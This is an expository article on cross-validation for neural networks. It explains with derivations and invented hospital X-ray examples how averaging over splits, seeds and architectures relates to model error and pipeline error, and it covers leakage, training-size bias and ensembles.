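# Cross-validation over seeds, architectures and hyperparameters: when the average over all trained models predicts future error

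## Cross-validation, training runs and the errors they measure

Cross-validation estimates how well a statistical or machine-learning procedure will predict new data. The analyst trains a model on one part of the available data, measures its errors on the rest, repeats this with other splits and averages the results. Statisticians developed the method between the 1930s and the 1970s, mostly for regression and classification with few observations, and it remains useful wherever data are scarce. Training a neural network twice on the same data gives different models if the random starting points differ, and the analyst must also choose the network's design and other settings before training. The analyst can vary the starting point, design and settings along with the data split, then average the errors of all the resulting models. The error this average estimates depends on how the analyst selected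 these variations and which future model the analyst has in mind.

### Training data, test data and loss

Suppose a hospital has 900 chest X-rays, each labelled by a radiologist as showing pneumonia or not. We write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. A model is a function $h$ that turns an image into a prediction $h(x)$, and a loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures the error in that prediction. The simplest loss for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the mean loss is the proportion of mistakes. For predicting a quantity, such as blood pressure, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

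Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the loss on the training examples is low. The model may have memorised those examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives this as the reason for never testing a model on its own training data. Researchers instead set some examples aside at random before training and compute the loss on those. These examples can stand in for new data as long as all the examples, old and new, are independent draws from the same distribution.

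A single split of this kind, the hold-out method, is wasteful with 900 images. The model can't train on the test images, and a small test set gives a noisy estimate of its error rate. If a model's true error rate is 12% and the hospital tests it on 180 images, the measured rate will have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points from the random selection of test images alone.

### k-fold cross-validation, step by step

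In k-fold cross-validation every example takes a turn in the test set:

1. Shuffle the $n$ examples and divide them into $k$ equal groups, the folds.
2. Put fold 1 aside and train a model $h_1$ on the other $k-1$ folds.
3. Compute the loss of $h_1$ on each example in fold 1.
4. Do the same for each remaining fold, training a new model from scratch each time.
5. Average the $n$ losses.

In symbols, with $F_j$ for the examples in fold $j$, the cross-validation average is

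$$\widehat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in F_j} \ell(h_j(x_i), y_i).$$

With 900 X-rays and five folds, each model trains on 720 images and is tested on the other 180. Each image is used once for testing and four times for training. The five models are not independent, because any two of them share 540 training images.

After computing the five scores, the hospital usually discards the five models and trains a sixth on all 900 images. It then uses this sixth model, which has no held-out score because no images remain to test it on.

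### Leave-one-out and repeated random splits

The number of folds can be as high as $n$, in which case each fold holds a single example and each model trains on all the others. This is called leave-one-out, and for the hospital it means training 900 models. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, credited the first clear general statement of the idea to Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey, who wrote in 1968 that it "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone went further and used the held-out losses to choose between predictors as well as to assess them. Stone also preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which "has a ring of excessive confidence about it". The simple hold-out was much older. In a 1931 educational study, Selmer Larson randomly divided a sample to see how far a regression's apparent accuracy shrank on fresh cases.

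According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009), Stone, David Allen and Seymour Geisser independently introduced leave-one-out cross-validation in 1974 and 1975, and Geisser proposed the k-fold version in 1975 as an alternative that takes less computation.

Repeated random splitting, or Monte Carlo cross-validation, came later. Arlot and Celisse trace it to Picard and Cook's *Cross-validation of regression models* (1984). The analyst draws a new, independent random split for every run, say 720 images for training and 180 for testing. The number of runs can therefore vary without changing the size of the training set. However, this method uses the data unevenly. After five random splits with a fifth of the images held out each time, about a third of the images ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) have never been in a test set, while others have been in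 two or three. Five-fold cross-validation tests each image exactly once with the same number of training runs.

Cross-validation methods all average hold-out estimates. In Arlot and Celisse's formal definition, choosing a method means choosing the list of training sets.

### What goes into one training run

The training set determines a linear regression model, but training a neural network also requires random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026), one seed controlled the initial weights of the network's last layer, the order of the images, the random distortions applied to them during training (augmentation) and the random switching off of units (dropout). It also controlled the split into training and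 validation images and the random steps in the search for good settings.

Using one seed for all of that is convenient but makes it hard to tell which source of randomness changed a score. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) therefore uses a "data seed" for the split and a separate model seed, and varies the data seed while keeping the model seed fixed. Buturović partly separated the sources by drawing five subsamples of each medical dataset and running the same five seeds on every subsample, which gave 25 combinations. Below, "seed" means the number that controls the random choices in training, and the split is drawn at random separately.

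Hyperparameters are the settings that somebody fixes before training, as opposed to the parameters that training fits. They include the learning rate (how large a step each adjustment takes) and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages overly complicated fits). The architecture, meaning the type, number and arrangement of the network's layers, belongs among them as well, and Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat it that way. With $T$ for the training set, $\lambda$ for the hyperparameters including the architecture, and $s$ for the seed, one training run is

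$$h = A(T, \lambda, s),$$

where $A$ is the learning algorithm and $h$ the finished model. Change any of the three inputs and a different model comes out. Fix all three and the same model should come out, apart from small differences in computer arithmetic, a residue that Bouthillier and colleagues measured by repeating training 200 times with every seed fixed.

Most people do not pick $\lambda$ by hand and leave it there. They tune it: a search program tries a number of settings, scores each on held-out data and keeps the best. Buturović's searches tried 50 configurations on the medical images, varying among other things the learning rate, the dropout rate and the number of passes through the data, and then retrained the winner on the full sample. Tuning is itself a function of the data and of chance. Write it as $\lambda = H(T, s)$, letting $s$ now cover the random steps of the search too,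 and the whole pipeline from data to final model becomes

$$P(T, s) = A\big(T,\, H(T, s),\, s\big).$$

### Three errors that are easy to confuse

The true error of one finished model is its expected loss on a new example $(X, Y)$:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big].$$

This is the *model error*. The expectation is taken over new examples, with the model held fixed. The hospital could measure it to any precision with enough new X-rays.

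Cross-validation trains several models, $h_1, \dots, h_K$, and each has a model error. Their mean,

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(h_j),$$

is the *average error of the trained models*. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, call it the k-fold test error. It resembles the cross-validation average, but the cross-validation average uses the losses on a limited number of held-out examples, whereas $\bar{R}$ uses the true errors, which nobody observes.

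The *pipeline error* leaves the particular models behind. It is the model error averaged over all the training sets of size $m$ that the population could have supplied, and over all the pipeline's random choices:

$$R_P(m) = \mathbb{E}_{T,\,s}\big[R(P(T, s))\big], \qquad |T| = m.$$

This number is fixed for a given population, pipeline and training size. The model error and the average error of the trained models change if the hospital starts again with another 900 patients.

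Some invented figures show how the three errors can differ. Suppose the five models from five-fold cross-validation have true error rates of 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14%, so the average error of the trained models is 12.4%. The hospital sees only their average held-out error, which might be 11.8% because the held-out images happened to be a little easy. The pipeline error for training sets of 720 might be 12.9%, if training on these 900 patients produced slightly better models than training on most samples would. The sixth model, trained on all 900 images and put into use, might have a model error of 11%.

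Someone about to deploy a model wants to know its model error, while someone comparing two learning methods wants the pipeline error, because the comparison should not depend on one sample or one lucky seed. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, assign the model error to a practitioner and the pipeline error to a researcher. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, similarly distinguish benchmarking trained predictors from benchmarking the algorithms that produce them. Some practitioners also care about the pipeline error. A hospital that retrains its model every month on new patients is deploying a pipeline, and over the years the pipeline error will matter to it more than the error of any one month's model.

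The average error of the trained models is a convenient centre for a confidence interval. Once the models are trained, the cross-validation average differs from it only because the number of held-out examples is finite. Few people want the average error for its own sake, since they are about to discard the models.

The literature disagrees about which error cross-validation should estimate. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) targets the error of one given model, because that is what the model's future users need. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) targets the pipeline error, and treats the error of the model at hand as roughly that number plus random noise that may be unrelated to the cross-validation estimate. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) likewise says that cross-validation estimates the algorithm's average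 error over random training sets of the reduced size (720 here, not 900), and "not necessarily that of the current estimator". If the last two are right, someone deploying a model wants to know that model's error but gets an estimate of the pipeline's average error.

Bayle and colleagues state in a footnote that their results for randomised algorithms hold conditional on the random seeds. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) require the algorithm's internal randomness to be either fixed or averaged out. If one seed is used throughout, cross-validation estimates the expected error of training with that seed, which may differ from the expected error over all seeds.

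### Redrawing the seed and the architecture as well

To bring the seeds and hyperparameters into the average, the analyst redraws them in every run. For runs $r = 1, \dots, K$:

1. Draw a random split of the data into a training part $T_r$ of size $m$ and a held-out part $V_r$.
2. Draw a new seed $s_r$.
3. Obtain hyperparameters $\lambda_r$, either by drawing an architecture and its settings from a list with stated probabilities, or by running the whole tuning search afresh on $T_r$.
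4. Train $h_r = A(T_r, \lambda_r, s_r)$.
5. Record $E_r$, the mean loss of $h_r$ on $V_r$.

After the last run, average the scores: $\widehat{R}_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_r E_r$.

If the hyperparameters are fixed, this is Monte Carlo cross-validation with a new seed for each split, which Eve and colleagues use. If every run tunes them afresh, it matches what Bouthillier and colleagues call the ideal estimator, except that they mostly draw their training sets by bootstrap (sampling with replacement). The tuning search must use only $T_r$, because $V_r$ is no longer held-out data if the search uses it even once. If the search runs its own cross-validation inside $T_r$, the whole procedure is nested cross-validation, which Stone described in 1974 as a "two-deep" analysis.

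Tuning afresh in each of a hundred runs, with 200 trial settings per run, takes about 20,000 trainings. Bouthillier and colleagues also study tuning once and reusing the winning settings in every run, which takes about 300 trainings in all. This second method redraws the split and the seed for each run but keeps the same settings, so its average applies to the pipeline with those settings.

The analyst can also train a model for every combination of fold, architecture and seed. Suppose the hospital divides its 900 X-rays into three folds and trains two architectures, A and B, with two seeds each. That makes twelve models, each trained on 600 images and tested on the other 300. The table gives invented held-out error rates in per cent.

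| Held-out fold | A, seed 1 | A, seed 2 | B, seed 1 | B, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Fold 2 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Fold 3 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 17 |

The twelve scores average 15%, although none of the models scored 15%. The worst A model made 14% errors and the best B model 16%. The average estimates the error of a model trained on 600 new X-rays with a new seed, where a fair coin toss decides between A and B, which is not how hospitals choose their software.

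If the hospital had settled on A before looking at any scores, the relevant average would be 12%, the mean for the six A models. If it plans to run a tuning search each time it retrains, it should include the search in each run and average the scores of the models the search picks. The gap here is wide enough that the search would probably pick A every time, so the average would again be near 12%. If the hospital keeps the model that scored 10%, it has selected a low score that may be partly due to luck.

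Drawing seeds with equal probability is natural because there is no reason to prefer one over another, but architectures have no natural probabilities. The equal weights on A and B came from the layout of the table. A hospital that would choose A nine times in ten should weight the two averages by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives $0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times 18 = 12.6\%$. The mean estimates the right pipeline error only if the analyst draws splits, seeds and architectures in the same way as the pipeline that will produce the future model, at the same training size.

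## Proofs about the mean: when averaging over all runs gives the right expected error

If the hospital repeated its whole study many times, each time with 900 new patients, new splits and new seeds, it would get a different cross-validation average each time. An estimate is unbiased if its mean over all such repetitions equals the target. The cross-validation average is an unbiased estimate of the pipeline error at the training size of the runs. The proof is short and doesn't require the runs to be independent, which matters because they all reuse the same 900 X-rays.

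### The derivation

The $n$ examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the hospital draws the split for run $r$ without looking at them. The training part $T_r$ and the held-out part $V_r$ are therefore independent samples. The finished model $h_r = P(T_r, s_r)$ depends only on the training part and the seed. (If the run draws its architecture from a list, count that draw among the random choices in $s_r$.) Every example in $V_r$ is new to this model, so the expected score is the model error:

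$$\mathbb{E}[E_r \mid T_r, s_r] = R(h_r).$$

Averaging both sides over training sets and seeds gives the pipeline error:

$$\mathbb{E}[E_r] = \mathbb{E}_{T,s}\big[R(P(T,s))\big] = R_P(m).$$

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even if the terms depend on each other. For $K$ runs, then,

$$\mathbb{E}[\widehat{R}_K] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[E_r] = R_P(m).$$

The number of runs cancels out of the expectation, so an estimate from one run is as unbiased as an average over a thousand. Arlot and Celisse point out that the expectation depends only on the training size. A single hold-out with 720 training images, five-fold cross-validation and a thousand random splits of 720 and 180 all have the same mean. Eve and colleagues add the small caveat that the result holds only approximately for stratified splits, because the analyst has to look at the labels to keep the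 proportion of each label the same in both parts.

Correlation between runs affects the variance of their average score but not its mean. If two scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance is $\tau$, their average has variance $(\sigma^2 + \tau)/2$. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) describes an extreme case from Kearns and Ron. A learning rule counts the positive examples in its training set. If the count is even, it predicts "positive" for everybody, and otherwise "negative". Half the population is positive, so the true error is 50% either way.

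On a sample with an odd number of positives, leave-one-out gives an error estimate of 0%. Removing a positive leaves an even count, so the rule correctly predicts "positive", and removing a negative leaves an odd count, so it correctly predicts "negative". On a sample with an even number of positives, every prediction is wrong and the estimate is 100%. The two cases are equally likely, so the mean estimate is 50%. This equals the true error, so the estimate is unbiased, even though it is off by 50 percentage points on every sample.

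An analyst who used only independent runs would have very few. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, put the number at $n/(m+1)$, rounded down, which is one for $n = 900$ images and a training size of $m = 720$. They instead recommend averaging over every possible split of a given size. For algorithms without internal randomness, this average has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator of the error at that size.

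The derivation concerns the pipeline that produced the runs. For the same number to be the expected error of the model that the hospital deploys, four conditions must hold:

- Future X-rays come from the same distribution as the 900.
- Nothing in a run, including preprocessing and tuning, used that run's held-out images.
- The final model trains on as many examples as the tested models did.
- The final run draws its seed and hyperparameters in the same way as the tested runs.

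If the distribution changes, the average remains unbiased for the error on the old distribution. Suppose the pipeline errs on 10% of adults' X-rays and 20% of children's, and one patient in ten is a child, so the pipeline error is 11%. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and half its patients are children, the error rises to 15%. The average over runs scored on the old mix of patients would still estimate 11%, however many runs were added.

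### Held-out data that reach the training run

The first line of the derivation fails if the model depends on $V_r$ in any way. Practitioners call this leakage, and it's easy to cause by accident because many steps in a pipeline learn from data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists filling in missing values, normalisation, feature selection, class rebalancing, augmentation, probability calibration and the choice of a decision threshold among these steps. All of them have to be fitted on the current training part alone.

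*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured how much five common leakage mistakes change a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The experiment compared each leaky pipeline with a clean one on the same split, giving 600 pairs across eight tabular datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits.

| Step that used held-out data | Mean gain in AUC (points) | 95% interval |
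|---|---|---|
| Replacing categories by their average label | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Selecting features by their relation to the label | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying a fifth of the test examples into training | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling features | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling in missing values with medians | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

For the top row, Sharma added a category of pure noise to each dataset, with about five examples per value, and replaced each value with the average label of its examples. If the analyst does this before splitting, a held-out example's own label makes up about a fifth of the average that replaces its category, so the model can partly infer that label. The gain rose to 5.87 points with two examples per value and fell to 0.61 with fifty.

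The two mistakes that didn't involve the labels did almost no harm here, but such mistakes can do harm elsewhere. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) found that selecting features by their variance, grouping rare categories and rescaling can each produce a large bias if done before splitting the data. This leakage can make a pipeline look better or worse than it is.

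Duplicates break the assumption that examples are independent. Two X-rays of the same patient, one on each side of a split, may have a similar effect even though they are not exact copies. The size of the effect depends on the learner. In Sharma's experiment, the copied examples raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by 0.65.

Tuning can leak as well. Suppose the hospital tunes once on 720 images and reuses the winning settings on new random splits. On average, 144 of the 180 images in each new held-out part had already been used to choose the settings, so the average over runs is no longer strictly unbiased. Early stopping, which ends training when the loss on a validation set stops improving, leaks if that validation set is $V_r$. Using only $T_r$ in each run, both for tuning and for the early-stopping validation set, prevents these leaks.

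### Training on fewer examples than the final model

How far the tested models fall short of a final model trained on everything depends on the learning curve, which is the pipeline error as a function of training size. Take the invented curve

$$R_P(m) = 0.05 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

No amount of data would remove the 5% error, but the rest shrinks as $m$ grows. With 1,000 examples, five-fold cross-validation trains on 800, and its average has expectation $0.05 + 2/\sqrt{800} = 12.1\%$. The final model trains on all 1,000 and has an expected error of $0.05 + 2/\sqrt{1000} = 11.3\%$. More runs would only estimate the 12.1% more precisely.

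| Method | Training size | Expected average | Excess over the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 500 | 13.9% | 2.6 points |
| 5-fold | 800 | 12.1% | 0.7 points |
| 10-fold | 900 | 11.7% | 0.3 points |
| Leave-one-out | 999 | 11.3% | 0.003 points |

On this curve, five-fold cross-validation overstates the removable part of the error by $1/\sqrt{0.8} - 1$, or about 12%, at every dataset size. This bias is 2.4 points with 100 examples and 0.07 points with 100,000, so it is mainly a problem for small datasets.

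A simulation in *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) shows the same effect with real algorithms. The data were artificial, so the cross-validation estimates could be compared with true performance on new cases. Cross-validation gave a noticeably lower AUC than the true AUC of the model trained on the whole sample. The estimates agreed much better with the true performance of models retrained on 90% of the sample, so most of the discrepancy came from the difference in training size.

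Cross-validation is pessimistic, and therefore safe, if the learning curve falls. It usually does, but Arlot and Celisse name a standard exception, the classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) stresses that more data can make a learner worse in expectation, not just on an unlucky sample. In one known pattern, called peaking, the error falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again as the training set grows. For a classical linear classifier, the peak occurs where the number of training examples equals the number of features. If the peak is at 1,000 examples, models trained on 800 may do better than the final model trained on all 1,000, and the cross-validation average will then be too optimistic.

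How common this is depends on the learner. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed learning curves for 28 learners, including a trivial baseline, on 265 datasets. They compared every pair of training sizes on each curve, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found about 14% of curves significantly ill-behaved. The rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression, 27.9% for a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) and 45.7% for quadratic discriminant analysis. These figures include curves that fall all the way but bend irregularly, and a bend alone doesn't make cross-validation optimistic. The share of curves that rise somewhere is therefore smaller, though the test was cautious and may have missed some.

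Burman proposed a correction for the training-size bias in 1989. Write $\widehat{R}_{\text{all}}(h)$ for the mean loss of a model on all $n$ examples, including those it trained on, and $h_{\text{full}}$ for the final model. The corrected estimate is

$$\widehat{R}_{\text{corr}} = \widehat{R} + \widehat{R}_{\text{all}}(h_{\text{full}}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\widehat{R}_{\text{all}}(h_j).$$

The last two terms estimate how much the extra data improve the model. The correction removes the bias in large samples for least-squares linear regression, but it can fail badly for a network that memorises its training examples. Such a network has zero loss on its training data, so $\widehat{R}_{\text{all}}(h_{\text{full}})$ is 0, and each fold model's loss on the whole sample is its held-out loss divided by $k$. The formula then reduces to $\widehat{R}(1 - 1/k)$. In the example above, this gives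 80% of 12.1%, or 9.7%, which is further from the true 11.3% than the uncorrected figure.

### Drawing the architecture as deployment will

Suppose the architecture for each tested run, A or B, is chosen by a fair coin toss, which gives them equal weight, as in the earlier table. If A errs on 10% of new X-rays and B on 20% at the training size in question, the expected average error is 15%. This is the right expected error for the final model if its architecture is also chosen by a fair coin toss. If the hospital always deploys A, 15% is five percentage points too high, and averaging over more runs won't correct it.

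Reweighting repairs this. Let $q_a$ be the probability of architecture $a$ in the tested runs, $p_a$ its probability in deployment and $R_a$ its pipeline error. Multiply each score by $p_a/q_a$ for the architecture $a_r$ that the run used, and the expectation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_{a_r}}{q_{a_r}}\,E_r\right] = \sum_a q_a\,\frac{p_a}{q_a}\,R_a = \sum_a p_a R_a,$$

which is the expected error under deployment. Any architecture that deployment might use has to appear in the tests, since nobody can reweight scores that don't exist.

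For a hospital that always deploys A, the weights are 2 for A and 0 for B. The weighted average is unbiased, but it varies with the number of tosses that come up A. If every A model scores exactly 10%, the average is $(6 \times 2 \times 10\%)/10 = 12\%$ when six of ten tosses come up A and 8% when four do. It's better to average the scores within each architecture first and then weight those averages by $p_a$, as with the nine-in-ten hospital earlier. Here that gives 10% in both cases.

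The weights must not depend on the held-out scores. If the hospital deployed the best-scoring model, for example, a model that scored well by luck would get more weight because of that luck.

Reweighting also fails when a tuning search chooses the architecture from the training data, even if the search never uses the held-out data. Suppose architecture A has an error of 10% with half of all possible training sets and 20% with the other half, and B does the reverse. Both average 15%, so every reweighting gives 15%. A search that always picks the better architecture for the training set would produce a pipeline with an error of 10%. To estimate that figure, the hospital has to repeat the search in each run.

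Seeds rarely need weights, because most people draw them at random in both testing and deployment. Holding some sources of randomness fixed does not bias the average for the hospital's purpose if the hospital will keep the same sources fixed in deployment, although Bouthillier and colleagues call such an average a "biased estimator".

### Deploying a random choice among the trained models

The hospital could avoid the question of training size by deploying the models it has already tested instead of training a final one. Blum and colleagues analyse a predictor that answers each new case with one of the $k$ fold models, picked at random. Its true error is exactly $\bar{R}$, the average error of the trained models. The k-fold estimate therefore has the right expected value for this predictor, without any assumption about the learning algorithm. They call the model retrained on all the data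 "untested" and note that guarantees for it need further assumptions.

Their main theorem compares the k-fold estimate with a single hold-out of the same fold size. For every power $a \ge 1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\widehat{R} - \bar{R}\big|^a \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|E_1 - R(h_1)\big|^a.$$

With $a = 1$ this compares the average size of the miss, and with $a = 2$ the mean squared miss. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex (upward-curving) function, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. The k-fold miss is the average of the $k$ separate misses,

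$$\widehat{R} - \bar{R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(E_j - R(h_j)\big),$$

and $|x|^a$ is convex, so

$$\big|\widehat{R} - \bar{R}\big|^a \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|E_j - R(h_j)\big|^a.$$

Before we see the data, the $k$ folds are interchangeable, so every term on the right has the same expectation as the first, which completes the proof. The proof does not require independent folds. It also applies to runs that redraw the split, seed and architecture, as long as every run draws them in the same way.

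Averaging can reduce the mean squared miss while making misses above a certain size more common. The paper illustrates this with a coin that lands heads once in 100 flips. One flip gives an estimate of 0 or 1, and it misses the true rate by more than one percentage point only when the coin lands heads, 1% of the time. The average of ten flips misses by more than one point almost 10% of the time, but those misses are much smaller, and the mean squared miss is a tenth as large.

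Blum and colleagues also prove that the k-fold estimate is strictly better, in variance and higher moments, when $k$ lies strictly between 2 and $n$. This needs mild conditions, among them that the order of the training examples doesn't matter. At $k = n$ the parity rule shows why strict improvement can fail: all the leave-one-out misses are identical, so averaging them changes nothing. A last theorem bounds the probability of a large miss,

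$$\Pr\big(\widehat{R} - \bar{R} > \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n/k},$$

with the same bound for misses in the other direction. This is the standard Hoeffding bound for a test set of $n/k$ examples. For 1,000 examples in five folds it allows a miss of 8.7 points with probability 5%. That is a worst-case guarantee, and it gives no credit for having tested on all 1,000 examples.

### Deploying the average of the models' predictions

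Few people would want a randomly chosen model to make their diagnosis. Averaging the predictions of several models is more natural, and software does this routinely. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020) describes a system that trains models on $k$ folds and averages their predictions, a method earlier called "cross-validated committees". The benchmark in *Beyond IID* (2026) also averages the fold models of its traditional learners instead of retraining on all the data, partly because retraining would leave no validation data for early stopping.

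For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality applies again, this time to the predictions. With $\bar{h}$ for the averaged predictor,

$$\ell(\bar{h}(x), y) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell(h_j(x), y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\bar{h}) \le \bar{R}.$$

The cross-validation average therefore estimates an upper bound on the error of the averaged predictor. Suppose three models predict 8, 10 and 12 and the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, with a mean of 2.67. The average prediction is 10, and its squared error is 0.

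For squared loss the gap has an exact formula. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) gives it in a version due to Krogh and Vedelsby:

$$(\bar{h} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}(h_j - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}(h_j - \bar{h})^2.$$

The last term is the spread of the predictions around their own average, and it doesn't involve $y$. If the true value had been 13, the mean squared error would have been 11.67 and the squared error of the average prediction would have been 9, so the gap would still have been 2.67. A hospital predicting blood pressure could therefore measure the spread on new patients whose blood pressure nobody has taken yet, and subtract it from the cross-validation average to get an unbiased estimate of the averaged predictor's error.

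So averaging improves the predictor but makes the plain k-fold estimate of its error less accurate. Blum and colleagues mention this trade-off. The exception is absolute loss when labels are 0 or 1 and predictions lie between them. The loss is then linear in the prediction, so the error of the averaged prediction equals the average error of the individual predictions.

The 0-1 loss is not convex, and for class labels the usual way to combine models is a majority vote. A vote can do worse than its members. Suppose 51 of 101 models are wrong on a fifth of the images and all are right on the rest. The average error is 10.1% and the vote's error is 20%. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, note that twice the average error is the worst possible result. They then give a condition, "competence", that rules such cases out. Let $W$ be the proportion of models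 that are wrong on a random example. The set of models is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and ½,

$$\Pr\big(W \in [t, \tfrac12)\big) \ge \Pr\big(W \in [\tfrac12, 1-t]\big).$$

Competence roughly means that the right answer wins narrow votes at least as often as it loses equally narrow ones. Under this condition, the vote's error rate is never higher than the models' average, and it is lower by at most the rate at which two randomly drawn models disagree. If the models err on 12% of images on average and disagree on 3%, the vote's error lies between 9% and 12%. Competence held in all their experiments, which included image classifiers, language models and random forests. It is not guaranteed, however, and the 101 models above are a counterexample.

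*Better by Default* (2024) compared averaging fold models with retraining on all the data, using tabular datasets. Averaging five fold models of LightGBM, a decision-tree method, reduced the error by about 3 to 5% relative to one fold model. Retraining five models on all the data and averaging them was mostly better still, but the retrained models have no held-out scores.

### Choosing settings on each split and then averaging

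Aggregated hold-out splits the data at random several times. For each split, the analyst trains a model with every candidate setting on the training part and selects the one with the lowest loss on the held-out part. The final predictor is the average of the selected models, without retraining. *Aggregated Hold-Out* (Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle, 2021) gave the first theoretical guarantees for this method, which brain-imaging researchers were already using.

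When the risk is convex in the predictions, Jensen's inequality again shows that averaging the selected models' predictions is, on average, at least as good as using a single selected model. Averaging the selected settings and training one model with the result has no such guarantee, because the risk need not be convex in a setting such as the regularisation strength, so the average of two good settings can be a bad one.

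Maillard and colleagues also compare the method with an oracle that knows the true errors and picks the best setting every time. For a class of kernel regression methods, and with $\mathcal{E}$ for the error in excess of the best possible predictor's, they prove that for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(\text{averaged winners})\big] \le (1+\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\lambda \mathcal{E}(A(T,\lambda))\big] + \text{remainder}.$$

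The remainder shrinks as the held-out part grows, and increases only slowly with the number of candidate settings. The oracle on the right also trains on only $m$ of the $n$ examples, so the training-size gap remains. The guarantee is weaker for a majority vote in two-class problems, where the excess error is at most three times the oracle's, plus a remainder, under a condition on how often the two labels are nearly equally likely.

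In simulations, the method clearly beat a single hold-out, and most of the gain came from the first five splits. It did not always beat methods without the guarantee. One regression experiment used 500 observations per sample, 18 candidate settings and 1,000 repetitions. With five splits, each training on 80% of the data, aggregated hold-out on folds had an error 0.00195 above the oracle's, compared with 0.00151 for a method that averages the chosen regularisation strengths.

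These guarantees concern the quality of the final predictor. Each winner had the lowest held-out loss among its competitors, so the average of the winners' losses tends to be too low. To estimate the averaged predictor's error without that bias, the analyst has to reserve further data before the first split, run the whole procedure on the rest, and score the averaged predictor on the reserved data.

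## Proofs about one model: how far it can lie from the average

The hospital uses one model. The cross-validation average has the same expected value as that model's error, apart from the effect of the difference in training size, but in any one study the two may be far apart. The gap depends on how much model errors vary from run to run and on whether the average tends to rise and fall with them.

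### The four parts of the gap

Let $h_{\text{full}}$ be the final model, trained on all $n$ examples. Its error varies with the patients in the study and with the seed, and has mean $R_P(n)$. The cross-validation average $\widehat{R}$ has mean $R_P(m)$. The expected squared difference between two random quantities is the squared difference of their means plus the variance of their difference, so

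$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R} - R(h_{\text{full}}))^2\big] = \big(R_P(m) - R_P(n)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R}) + \mathrm{Var}\big(R(h_{\text{full}})\big) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\widehat{R}, R(h_{\text{full}})\big).$$

The first term is the bias from training on fewer examples. The next two are the variance of the estimate and the spread of model errors over repetitions of the study. The covariance reduces the gap if the estimate tends to be low in studies where the final model is good.

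Suppose the bias is 0.7 percentage points, and the standard deviations of the estimate and the model error are 1.2 and 1.0 points. If the two are uncorrelated, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between them is $\sqrt{0.49 + 1.44 + 1.00} = 1.71$ points. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 1.32. The typical gap between the estimate and the pipeline error $R_P(n)$ is 1.39 points whatever the correlation, because the pipeline error doesn't vary. The estimate is therefore typically closer to the model error than to the pipeline error only if the correlation is above 0.42.

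More runs on the same 900 patients reduce only the part of $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{R})$ that comes from the random splits and seeds. They leave the spread of model errors as it was. Part of that spread can't be predicted at all, because the final training draws a new seed that is independent of everything in the tested runs. With $D$ for the whole dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R} - R(h_{\text{full}}))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{R} - \mathbb{E}[R(h_{\text{full}}) \mid D])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R(h_{\text{full}}) \mid D)\big].$$

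The last term is the variance of the model error over seeds with the data held fixed. Retraining experiments can measure this variance. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the typical gap is at least 0.5 points, however many runs the hospital adds.

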